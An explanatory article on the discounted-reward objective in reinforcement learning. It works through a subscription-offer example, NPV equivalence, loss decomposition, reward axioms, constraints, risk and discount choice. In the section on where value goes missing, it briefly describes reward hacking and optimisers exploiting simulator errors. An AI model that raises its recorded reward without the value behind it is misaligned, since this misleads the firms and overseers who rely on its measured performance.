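# The expected discounted reward objective in reinforcement learning, and when maximising it produces business value

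## What the objective says, with an example used throughout

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make a series of decisions. The software acts, the world responds, and a program scores the result with a number called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the software so that it collects more reward in later runs. Companies use these methods to recommend products, bid for advertising space, set prices, manage stock and train language models that write code. Most of these systems maximise some version of the expected sum of discounted rewards, written J(π). A firm gains from a higher J(π) only if the rewards measure something that benefits the firm, and only if the runs used to estimate J(π) resemble those in production.

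### Terms and notation

A subscription service, for example, can send each subscriber an upgrade offer once a month. The software that decides whether to send it is the *agent*. The subscriber, the billing system and whatever else responds to the offer make up the *environment*. Time runs in steps, here months, numbered from t = 0. At each step the agent takes an *action* a_t (send the offer, or don't), the environment changes, and the training system records a *reward* r_t.

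The *state* s_t is everything that determines what happens next. The *observation* is the part of the state, sometimes a small part, that the agent receives. A subscriber who has decided to cancel next week is in a different state from one who hasn't, yet their billing records may be identical. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the standard name *Markov decision process* when the agent receives the whole state and *partially observable* Markov decision process when it doesn't. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. One can always meet this condition by including the history in the state.

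The agent chooses actions using a *policy*, π, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

Rewards can be anything a programmer can compute, but in commercial problems money is the obvious choice. *Objectives* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a vendor selling concert tickets at a standard and a VIP price. The state is the number of unsold tickets and the time left. The action is whether to accept a request for a standard ticket, and the reward is the expected revenue in the next time step. Accepting always brings in more revenue immediately, but it may be a mistake because the seat might have sold later at the VIP price. To compare policies, the vendor therefore needs a way to add up rewards over time.

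The *return* is that sum for one run, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

The objective is its average:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ]

Here Σ sums over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, ..., γ^t is the weight on a reward that arrives t steps from now, and E is the expectation, the average over all the runs that could occur when decisions follow π. Van Roy points out that an average is unavoidable because we choose the policy before the rewards arrive.

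J(π) averages over several sources of chance. Murphy writes the probability of a run as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks that action, the probability that the environment moves to that next state, and the probability of that reward. The policy sets only the action probabilities and the environment sets the rest, so J(π) depends on which environment the policy runs in.

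### When J is a net present value

Finance has a formula of the same shape. Brealey, Myers and Allen, in *Net Present Value and Other Investment Criteria*, a chapter of their corporate finance textbook, value a project by forecasting its cash flows C_0, C_1, C_2 and so on, and discounting them at the opportunity cost of capital, the return that shareholders could earn elsewhere on assets of equal risk. With k for that cost per step,

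NPV = C_0 + C_1/(1+k) + C_2/(1+k)² + …

If the reward r_t is the cash flow C_t and γ is 1/(1+k), each term of the return equals the corresponding term of the NPV, so J(π) is the expected net present value of running the policy π.

The substitution works only if the cash flows are incremental, which means the cash the firm receives with the project minus what it would have received without it. Brealey and colleagues specify cash rather than accounting income, and give the example of a factory built on land the firm already owns. Without the factory, the firm would have sold the land for $100,000, so the land costs the project $100,000. A before-and-after comparison misses this cost because the firm owns the land both times. Similarly, J(π) minus J of the incumbent, the system already in production, measures what a policy caused, provided the rewards are net cash flows and both terms cover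 the same months and the same customers. Cash that neither policy affects appears in both terms and cancels out. Comparing this year's revenue with last year's doesn't measure what the policy caused.

Solving the substitution for k gives k = (1−γ)/γ, and *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) lists this interest rate among the meanings γ can carry. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares discounting across biology, economics and machine learning, describes another common reading, in which γ is the probability that the interaction continues for another step and 1−γ is the probability that it ends. Van Roy shows that the two calculations match exactly. If a random lifespan has a 1−γ chance of ending at each step, the total undiscounted reward over that lifespan, averaged over lifespans, equals the discounted sum. A subscription business has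 both an interest rate and customers who leave, and it is safest to account for them separately.

Some published systems have an objective that matches a commercial figure. For a shopping search engine, *Reinforcement Learning to Rank in E-Commerce Search Engine* (2018) proves that with γ = 1 the expected sum of rewards over a search session equals the expected gross merchandise volume, the total that buyers pay. *Automatic Representation for Lifetime Value Recommender Systems* (2017) defines a customer's lifetime value as the expected discounted reward from that customer's current state. Neither result makes J a net present value, because a marketplace usually passes most of its merchandise volume on to the sellers, and how well "lifetime value" measures commercial value depends on the reward used to calculate it.

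### Hold and Send

In the subscription example, each subscriber yields $20 a month, net of the cost of serving them. In a month when the service sends a subscriber the upgrade offer, that subscriber yields $5 more on average, but the offer also annoys people and raises the chance that they leave at the end of the month from 2% to 4%. Subscribers who leave never come back. The discount factor is 0.99 a month, which corresponds to a cost of capital of 1/0.99 − 1, or about 1.01% a month (12.8% a year, compounded).

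There are two policies to compare. *Hold* never sends the offer. *Send* sends it every month.

Let V be the value of a current subscriber under Hold. The service receives $20 now. With probability 0.98 the subscriber is still there next month, in exactly the same position as today and so worth V again, discounted by 0.99. Therefore

V = 20 + 0.99 × 0.98 × V

and solving for V,

Hold = 20 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.98) = 20 / 0.0298 = $671.1

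The same steps for the other policy give

Send = 25 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.96) = 25 / 0.0496 = $504.0

Switching a subscriber from Hold to Send costs the firm $167.1 in expected present value, about a quarter of what the subscriber was worth. The example discounts for departures through the environment's probabilities (0.98 and 0.96) and uses γ only for the cost of capital.

The objective takes an expectation over runs, and the policy affects both the rewards along a run and how likely each run is. For a subscriber who stays exactly twelve months, the return is $227.2 under Hold and $284.0 under Send. Send returns 25% more for any fixed length of stay, so comparing customers of equal tenure would suggest that the offers pay. Hold has the higher expected return because the average stay is 50 months under Hold and 25 under Send.

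### How training raises J

With two policies and known probabilities, a pocket calculator is enough. Real policies have millions or billions of adjustable parameters, collectively θ, and nobody knows the environment's probabilities. *Policy-gradient* methods get round this by sampling. The trainer lets the current policy act for a batch of runs and computes the return of each one. It subtracts a baseline, typically the return one would have expected anyway. It then nudges θ so that the actions in better-than-baseline runs become more probable and the actions in worse runs less so. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the nudge for each action is

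(return − baseline) × ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where the second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the action a_t more likely. Averaged over many runs this points in the direction in which J rises fastest. The environment's own probabilities don't depend on θ and drop out of the calculation, which is why the trainer needs only an environment to run and no description of it. Applied to the subscription service, a policy that starts by sending the offer half the time is worth $566.8, and training on enough sampled subscribers drives the sending probability towards zero.

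A language model fits this notation fairly easily. In Van Roy's version for mathematics problems, each action is one token (a fragment of text), the state is the text so far, and the reward is zero until the model finishes with a verifiably correct solution. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses. When the model gives a single reply and a scorer grades it, the episode has one step and J is the expected score. When the model works as an agent, calling tools and reading their output, the episode has many steps, the model observes only part of the state, and the objective is the full discounted sum.

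Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial agent of the second kind, a model that edits software. The environment is a codebase in an isolated container. An action is one or more tool calls, and the policy gives the probability of the next action based on the user's request and every earlier action and tool response in the session. Cursor samples a group of attempts at each task, scores them and applies a policy gradient. The rewards cover the code's correctness, brevity and quality, as well as communication style, with a penalty for long effort. J is well defined for this agent, but it isn't a net present value because the rewards aren't in dollars. Linking code quality to Cursor's earnings requires evidence from outside the training run.

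### Where the value goes missing

So training raises the average of the rewards it records, in the environment it samples from. Write Ĵ(π) for that quantity. Write U(π) for the true value, the expected present value of the cash the firm would receive from π in production. Let π* be the best policy available, the one with the highest U, and let π̂ be the policy that training delivers. The firm's loss is U(π*) − U(π̂), and it splits into three parts:

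U(π*) − U(π̂) = [U(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − U(π̂)]

This holds without any assumptions because Ĵ(π*) and Ĵ(π̂) cancel. The first bracket is how much the training objective undervalues the best policy. The middle bracket measures how well the optimiser maximised that objective, and it is zero or negative if training found the maximum of Ĵ. The last bracket is how much the objective overvalues the policy the firm is about to ship.

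Suppose the service knows from years of records that its normal churn is 2%, but it has never sent an upgrade offer. It tries the offer on 200 subscribers for a month. On average 8 would leave, but by luck only 5 do, so the service estimates churn under Send at 2.5% and Ĵ(Send) at 25/(1 − 0.99 × 0.975) = $719.4. This is higher than the $671.1 for Hold, so the service adopts Send. The first bracket is zero because the estimate for Hold was right. The middle bracket is 671.1 − 719.4 = −$48.3, which is negative because Send was an improvement by the training objective. The last bracket is 719.4 − 504.0 = $215.4. The three brackets sum to $167.1, the amount the firm loses on each subscriber.

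Five or fewer people would leave in about 19% of such trials. If 12 people leave, the estimate for Send falls to $360.2, which is also badly wrong, but the service keeps Hold and loses nothing. Although the estimate of churn is unbiased, only underestimates lead the service to switch to Send.

That asymmetry is quite general. Ĵ(π) equals U(π) plus the error Ĵ(π) − U(π), so a procedure that increases Ĵ can do so by increasing either term, and it does not distinguish between them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved for decision analysis that you should expect the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their illustrations, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages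 0.85, all of it error. With ten options it would average 1.54. Policy training searches over far more than ten options.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied the argument to robots that learn in simulators. No simulator models the physics exactly, and the optimiser exploits the errors if doing so improves the simulated score, sometimes with behaviour that would damage the real robot. They also showed that a policy optimised over a finite sample of simulated worlds looks better on average than it is, even when the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased.

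*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) derives the same three-way split for policies trained on a fixed log of past data, and explains why the last bracket causes trouble. In the simplest case, unbiased errors cancel out in the first bracket because the best policy π* doesn't depend on the data. They don't cancel out in the last bracket, because the trained policy π̂ comes from the same data as the errors. An action can look like the best one just because the log contains it only once. Jin, Yang and Wang therefore subtract from each estimate a penalty as large as its plausible error, so that with high probability the last bracket isn't positive. The resulting policy avoids whatever the data cover poorly, including some actions that would have worked.

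Ĵ doesn't have to be accurate. If it overstated every policy by the same $100, the first and last brackets would cancel and the firm would lose nothing. The damage comes from errors that differ between policies, especially those that favour a bad one. This is presumably why a more accurate simulator doesn't always produce a better policy. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) makes this observation about systems with randomness, and proposes tuning the simulator for the resulting policy's real performance instead of for predictive accuracy.

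Reinforcement learning research concentrates on the middle bracket. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who spend their effort estimating objectives and the laws of motion, with engineers, who typically take both as given and ask how to compute a good policy. The middle bracket matters to a business too, but if Ĵ is faulty, an excellent optimiser will arrive faster at policies that exploit the faults.

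Those faults have two sources, the *reward* and the *environment*. If r_t counts accepted offers instead of net cash, for example, then Ĵ and U add up different things, and the difference appears in the first and last brackets. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the recorded reward without raising the value behind it. If the simulated subscribers are more patient than the real ones, then Ĵ averages over the wrong runs, and the error appears in the same two brackets even if every reward is correct. Cursor addresses this by training its model with the same tools and software harness that the deployed product uses.

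The remaining condition, *observation*, affects U(π*) itself, so its effect is missing from all three brackets. The identity measures the loss against π*, the best *available* policy, and a policy can only act on what the agent receives. Suppose the upgrade offer drives away some subscribers and delights others, and nothing in the billing records distinguishes them. The best available policy may then be to send the offer to no one. A better-informed agent would send it only to the second group. It could never do worse than π*, since it is free to ignore the extra information, and it would probably do better. The service could therefore have a perfect reward, simulator and optimiser, find that U(π*) − U(π̂) is exactly zero, and still forgo the money. To recover it, the agent needs information that separates the two groups, such as a record of how each subscriber reacted to earlier offers.

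## Deciding whether the value at stake is an expected discounted sum

The three-way split of the loss assumes that the firm wants more expected present value, U(π), which is usually but not always reasonable. Maximising an expected discounted sum assumes that one number can hold everything that matters, that only the average of that number counts, and that a run is worth the sum of what its steps earned. Rawat illustrates the second assumption with a certain payoff of 100 and a coin flip that pays 0 or 200. The two are equal under J, but a firm that needs 100 to meet its payroll should take the certain payoff.

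### What the goal has to look like

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that maximising the expected sum of some reward can represent any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when it holds, by starting from preferences and asking when numbers can represent them. An outcome is a *history*, the sequence of observations and actions in a run. Because the world is uncertain, the firm has to compare *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to histories. It prefers one policy to another if it prefers the first policy's lottery to the second's at every sufficiently long horizon.

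Four conditions on these preferences come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

*Completeness* means that for any two lotteries, the firm either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It fails if managers cannot name any amount of revenue that would make up for one more misled pensioner, but are not indifferent either.

*Transitivity* means that a firm that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Individual managers rarely violate this, but committees can. Suppose sales ranks three offers in the order A, B, C, support ranks them B, C, A, and finance ranks them C, A, B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is a cycle that no reward function can reproduce.

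*Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. A firm that caps its risk of ruin violates this. Suppose its directors accept at most a 1% chance of ruin. They reject an expansion plan with high expected profits and a 1.5% chance of ruin, and keep the current, safe business. If there is then a 50% chance that a regulator will block the plan, the chance of ruin falls to 0.75% and the directors approve it, reversing their preference although the plan itself hasn't changed.

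*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A legal limit violates continuity if no amount of revenue can justify any risk of breaching it. Let A be a lucrative lawful year, B an ordinary lawful year, and C a year in which the firm breaks the law. If the firm refuses any chance of C, however small, no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. With a finite penalty in the reward, such a gamble always exists. If the penalty is $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of a breach has an expected cost of one dollar, so a policy that maximises expected reward will take that risk to gain two dollars.

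These four conditions guarantee that each whole history can be given a utility u such that the firm prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected u. One could define each step's reward as the change in u that the step causes, but that reward might depend on everything that happened before. Reinforcement learning normally uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) attributes this convention more to ease of computation than to expressive power, because Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, the step-by-step method behind many planning and learning algorithms.

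To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. For any step t and any two futures A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

A step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but only by a factor that is the same for every pair. If B is the empty future, which is worth zero, and r(t) is the worth of the step on its own, this becomes

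u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A)

Applying that repeatedly gives r(t_1) + γ(t_1) r(t_2) + γ(t_1) γ(t_2) r(t_3) and so on, which is a discounted sum. The theorem is that a preference satisfies all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 represent it. The discount may vary between transitions, so J with a constant γ is a special case.

A bonus for streaks breaks temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a contract pays a supplier $300 for three on-time months in a row and nothing otherwise. Two on-time months alone earn nothing, as does a late month followed by an on-time one. If an on-time month is added before each sequence, the first earns $300 and the second still earns nothing. The difference has gone from 0 to 300, and no γ(t) can scale 0 to 300. Adding history to the state fixes this. If the state includes the current number of consecutive on-time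 months, then "$300 for an on-time month when the count is two" is an ordinary Markov reward.

Trainers often add an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for choosing actions unpredictably, to keep the policy exploring. Independence implies that randomising between two equally good actions is exactly as good as taking either, but the bonus makes randomising better. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that the bonus is consistent with the axioms if independence applies only to the environment's randomness and not to the policy's own. A firm can avoid the conflict by treating the bonus as a training aid and leaving it out of the J it reports.

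### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Two years before the theorem, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for counterexamples in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered environments with finitely many states and defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when the state is only the current position. The policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" are all acceptable, and no reward makes exactly those four the best.

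Another of their counterexamples has a simple business version. A retailer wants its northern and southern sites to show different banners, and doesn't mind which site gets which. Suppose a reward makes both "red north, blue south" and "blue north, red south" optimal. Then either colour is optimal at each site, so showing red at both is also optimal, which the retailer wanted to rule out. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to temporal γ-indifference. Again, it can be fixed by including in the state what the other site is showing.

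To measure how often no suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets that had such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm, based on linear programming, that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It needs a complete description of the environment, so it is more useful for checking a toy version of a business problem than the real one.

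The result poses only a limited problem for firms. A firm that wants one particular policy can express it with a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with the policy, although writing that reward down requires already having the policy. The difficulties come from goals about patterns of behaviour, and adding information to the state resolves most of them.

The objective is harder to repair when a goal involves values that can't be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) objects that anyone who writes down a reward function has accepted all five axioms, usually without asking whether they suit the goal. Its main concern is completeness, since philosophers have long argued that values such as happiness and justice may have no common measure. It also points out that independence excludes many risk-sensitive goals. The paper recommends staying open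 to other ways of stating goals, including constraints and logical conditions.

The objection is right about what a reward function commits one to. But a deployed policy must act in every situation, and its actions trade one value against another even if nobody approved the exchange rate. For a company, the objection is probably best treated as a reason to have someone with authority set those rates, or limits instead, before an engineer picks a coefficient.

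### Limits that revenue can't buy off

Limits on actions are the easy case, because software can delete the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Limits on outcomes are harder. The standard formulation is a *constrained* Markov decision process. Alongside the reward, the system records a cost c_t at each step (tons of carbon, say), and the trainer looks for the policy that maximises J subject to

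E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d

where d is the limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity, so in general no ordinary reward replaces them. The usual solution method maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, raising the multiplier λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. The final λ is a *shadow price*, the value the firm would gain if the limit were one unit looser.

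Rawat simulates a factory that chooses how much to produce and whether to use dirty or clean energy, under a carbon budget of 31.35 tons (discounted, like the profits). The budget cuts the best achievable return from 273.0 to 186.4, and the shadow price is 1.20 per ton. The best policy randomises between dirty and clean energy in one state. At a carbon price of 1.20 the two are equally good there, so a fixed carbon penalty is not enough to determine the one mixture that uses up exactly the budget.

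This kind of constraint limits only the average, so a policy can exceed the limit in half its runs and still satisfy the constraint. A statute that applies every year therefore requires a constraint on each year.

BCOOLER, a system for cooling large buildings, had both kinds of limit. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google tested it with the equipment maker Trane at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The reward for each five-minute step was minus the energy the chiller plant used. The software guaranteed that its actions stayed within 59 limits. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, which it could only predict.

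At each step BCOOLER sampled 100,000 permitted settings. For each one, an ensemble of neural networks predicted the energy use and the restricted readings. The software discarded a setting unless

predicted reading + α × (disagreement within the ensemble) ≤ limit

and, except when exploring, chose the remaining setting with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for uncertainty. If no safe setting remained, control went back to the building's existing controller. The engineers had considered putting penalties in the reward instead, but found it very hard to get penalty values out of anyone. Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never needed to write their limits down as mathematics.

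In live tests of about three months per site, BCOOLER and the existing controller took alternate days, and the analysis compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. In the constraint results that Luo and colleagues show for one test, BCOOLER kept within the limits on sensor readings about as often as the existing controller. Both sometimes broke them, partly because some limits were initially too tight for either to meet. BCOOLER relied on predictions to stay within the limits, so it could also break them when those predictions were wrong.

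A video encoder also works under a limit, the target bitrate (bits per second of video). It chooses how strongly to compress each frame to get the best picture within that limit. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, adapted MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that had mastered chess and Go, to make these choices. The multiplier method worked poorly for them because the right λ differs between videos and between target bitrates.

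Their alternative, *self-competition*, keeps moving averages of the agent's past picture quality and overshoot for every pair of video and target. A new attempt earns +1 if it beats that record and −1 if it does worse. The scheme compares overshoot first, and compares quality only when both the record and the new attempt are within the limit. This ordering violates continuity because no gain in quality can make up for exceeding the limit. The scheme still produces a usable numerical reward by making it depend on history, and Mandhane and colleagues show that this amounts to a multiplier fixed at one when the state includes the moving averages.

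On 3,062 test clips, the resulting agent, MuZero-RC, exceeded the target on 20% of encodes, compared with 64% for the standard controller, and used 4.72% fewer bits for the same quality. A variant that also rewarded saving bits cut bitrate by 6.28% and exceeded the target on 16% of encodes. These are large improvements, but a limit exceeded on one encode in six is only a soft limit. Small overshoots are acceptable to streaming services in practice, and only about 2% of encodes exceeded the target by more than 5%. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic.

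### Rare, large losses

An expected sum can be the right objective and still be very hard to estimate. Suppose the subscription service considers a more aggressive offer that, excluding legal disputes, would raise the present value of a subscriber from $671.1 under Hold to $701.1. But one subscriber in a thousand ends up in a legal dispute that costs $50,000 in present value. The expected cost is 0.001 × 50,000 = $50 per subscriber, so a subscriber is worth $651.1 under the offer and the service should keep Hold.

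Let an episode be one subscriber's whole stay. The probability that 1,000 training episodes contain no dispute is

0.999^1000 = 0.368

So in 37% of training runs of this size, the loss never appears in the data and the offer looks $30 better than Hold. It takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dispute. Estimating the average cost with a standard error of $10 takes about 25,000 episodes, because the loss has a standard deviation of roughly $1,580 per episode.

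If the legal department already knows how likely a dispute is, the trainer can save computation by removing disputes from the simulation and deducting $50 from the reward when a subscriber first receives the offer. This leaves J unchanged and removes the noise that the disputes added. The deduction has to apply to the action that creates the risk, or the policy can't learn to avoid it.

Whether the average is the right objective for the firm depends on how much of the risk it can spread. A service with 100,000 subscribers would expect 100 disputes costing $5 million, give or take about $0.5 million, and could budget for them. A start-up with 100 subscribers and $40,000 in the bank would have a 9.5% chance of at least one dispute, which would bankrupt it. Having more subscribers doesn't help if the disputes come together, for example because one court ruling opens every customer's contract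 to dispute.

Sometimes the error is in the environment, not the expectation. If the start-up's simulator keeps adding revenue after the cash runs out, J understates the loss from bankruptcy. If the state includes the cash balance and bankruptcy ends the run, a bankrupt firm earns nothing further, and the ordinary expected sum accounts for that loss.

If the firm is averse to risk beyond that, it can replace the average with a *risk measure*, most commonly *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the dispute alone, the average loss is $1,000 in the worst 5% of episodes, $5,000 in the worst 1%, and the full $50,000 in the worst 0.1%. Choosing α is therefore a business decision. CVaR doesn't help with missing data either. If the 1,000 episodes contain no dispute, the estimated dispute loss is zero for every α.

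Optimising a risk measure of the total return usually requires a policy with memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 maximises the average total. If the objective is instead the average total minus more than twice its variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy that doesn't remember the first reward can't do this, but adding that reward to the state fixes the problem.

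Risk measures also call for caution in practice, because errors in learning can worsen results by more than the choice of risk measure improves them. Rawat trained a network to predict the whole distribution of returns in an inventory problem with occasional spikes in demand, then used it to choose orders by either the average return or the average of the worst 5%. Choosing by the worst 5% improved the average of those outcomes from −57.5 to −55.3, but the exact solution for the *average* return scored −51.5 on the same measure.

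### Whether the problem is sequential at all

A discounted sum is unnecessary if today's action has no effect on tomorrow's situation. A *contextual bandit* is a simpler method that chooses an action based on the details of each case and learns from the immediate result, treating every case as separate. An even simpler option is a *supervised* model that predicts an outcome, such as whether a customer will buy, with a rule that uses the prediction to choose an action. Rawat recommends reinforcement learning only when current actions change later states and rewards arrive with a delay, as when customers who get a discount learn to wait for the next one.

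One can test this on logged data. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe Facebook's platform for applied reinforcement learning, which includes a tool that examines a problem before any training. The tool fits a neural network that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. It then replaces one input at a time with its average value and measures how much worse the predictions become. Two checks follow:

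1. Do the state and the action help to predict the next state? If no state feature does, the problem isn't sequential. If the action doesn't, it has no visible influence on what comes next.
2. Is there a state feature that both responds to actions and predicts reward? If there isn't, the actions have no recorded route to later rewards. When no state feature predicts reward at all, it is enough to estimate the average return of each action.

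Gauci and colleagues call the checks heuristics, and report that they caught many badly posed problems early.

The subscription service passes both checks. The offer affects whether a subscriber stays another month, and a subscriber who has left pays nothing. A bandit that learned from each month's cash would choose Send, because $25 is more than $20, and would lose $167.1 per subscriber. But passing the checks doesn't prove that a sequential method is worth the extra effort. If the offer raised monthly churn from 2% to anything below about 2.75%, Send would be the better policy and the bandit would choose it.

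Failing these tests isn't conclusive either. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on the old cooling controller's logs often made predictions that didn't depend on the actions at all, because that controller had hardly varied them. Chiller settings do affect energy use, but the logs didn't contain the evidence. A subscription service that has never sent an offer would get the same misleading result, and would have to send some before the test could be informative.

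## Setting the time step, the horizon and the discount factor

Anyone who trains a policy on a sequential problem has to decide how long a time step lasts, how far ahead to count rewards and how steeply to discount later ones. In the subscription example, the discount factor alone can determine whether training produces Hold or Send.

γ can express the price of delay or the chance that the customer relationship ends. It can also make learning faster and steadier by giving less weight to distant rewards, which are hard to predict. The finance department knows the price of delay and customer records show how often people leave, but the best value for learning depends on the algorithm. If a single γ is used for all three purposes, nobody can check whether it is right for any of them.

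### The price of delay and the chance of an ending

If the annual cost of capital is K and there are n steps in a year, the price of delay is

γ = (1 + K)^(−1/n)

For the subscription service, K = 12.8% and n = 12 give the 0.99 used so far.

The chance that the process ends belongs in γ only if the policy can't influence it. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each month that a regulator closes the whole service, whatever offers it sends. Multiplying a discount factor of 0.99 by the 0.995 chance of staying open gives γ ≈ 0.985, which accounts for that risk correctly. Churn is different because the offers cause some of it. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* warns that a constant γ can misrepresent endings that depend on states or actions.

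In the example, the mistake is expensive because it makes training choose Send. Suppose an analyst removes departures from the simulator and instead multiplies the discount factor by the normal survival rate, which gives 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702. Hold is still correctly valued at 20/0.0298 = $671.1, but Send is now valued at 25/0.0298 = $838.9 because the simulator no longer links offers to departures.

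The opposite mistake is to count churn twice, by using 0.9702 in a simulator that also ends the episode when a subscriber leaves:

Hold = 20 / (1 − 0.9702 × 0.98) = $406.5

Send = 25 / (1 − 0.9702 × 0.96) = $364.4

Hold is still the better choice, but its lead has shrunk from $167.1 to $42.1 and its value is 39% too low. If the marketing department treated this value as the most it could pay to acquire a subscriber, it would refuse to spend $500 on one worth $671. When episodes end at departure, γ should therefore reflect only the cost of delay and any risks outside the policy's control.

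### The length of a step

A step should be about as long as the interval at which the firm can usefully change its decision. Shorter steps let the agent react sooner but make each decision matter less. One month of sending followed by Hold is worth 25 + 0.99 × 0.96 × 671.1 = $662.9, or $8.3 less than Hold throughout. If the service decided daily, and each day carried a thirtieth of the effect, one wrong day would cost about 28 cents. The subscriber's return would be just as noisy, so the learner would have to detect a much smaller difference.

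Whoever changes the step has to change γ as well:

new γ = old γ ^ (new step / old step)

A monthly discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a daily factor of 0.99^(1/30) = 0.99967. This conversion is easy to forget because 0.99 is a common default. Keeping 0.99 after moving to daily steps gives a monthly factor of 0.99^30 = 0.74. If the service still bills and sends offers monthly, the expected discounted reward is then $72.7 for Hold and $86.2 for Send, so training selects Send.

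The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), makes such errors easier to spot. It is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and here it has dropped from 100 months to 100 days. At γ = 0.99, rewards more than 100 steps away still carry 37% of the total weight, so the effective horizon isn't a cut-off.

Simulators often impose a cut-off by stopping every episode after a fixed number of steps. With the correct γ of 0.99 but episodes of 24 months, Hold scores $346.4 and Send $355.4, so training picks Send again. Hold scores higher only if episodes last at least 28 months. The trainer can correct for the cut-off by adding the estimated future value of a subscriber who is still there when the episode stops. It must not add this value for a subscriber who has left, so the simulator must report why each episode stopped. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit for training language-model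 agents that reports an episode as "terminated" if it ended naturally and "truncated" if it was cut off.

### Discounting as an aid to learning

Many algorithms estimate the value of a state in repeated passes, each of which replaces the old estimate with the reward plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. With exact averages, a pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. This guarantee doesn't hold at γ = 1. A lower γ also makes sampled returns less noisy, because uncertain future rewards count for less, but it introduces a bias towards the short term.

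*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) measured this trade-off on simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to visit 15 zones before any of them timed out. Episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps, and the goal was to maximise the total undiscounted reward. With PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, lower discount factors produced better final policies than γ = 1, even by the undiscounted total, although at γ = 0.99 a reward a thousand steps away has a weight of only 0.00004. Without discounting, the variance of the returns grew drastically with episode length.

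Li and colleagues then changed PPO so that its value network predicted the spread of returns as well as their mean, and its updates were smaller where that spread was large. With this change, training at γ = 1 did as well as or better than ordinary discounted PPO on all three tasks, and significantly better on the one with timeouts. Discounting had mostly been compensating for a poor value estimator, although training with discounting still tended to need less data.

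In the subscription example, one can calculate how much discounting is too much. Hold and Send score the same when

20 / (1 − 0.98γ) = 25 / (1 − 0.96γ)

which gives γ = 5/5.3 = 0.943, an effective horizon of just under 18 months. Below that, training favours Send:

| Monthly γ in training | Effective horizon | Score of Hold | Score of Send | Training delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 3.8 months | $72.7 | $86.2 | Send |
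| 0.90 | 10 months | $169.5 | $183.8 | Send |
| 0.95 | 20 months | $289.9 | $284.1 | Hold |
| 0.99 | 100 months | $671.1 | $504.0 | Hold |

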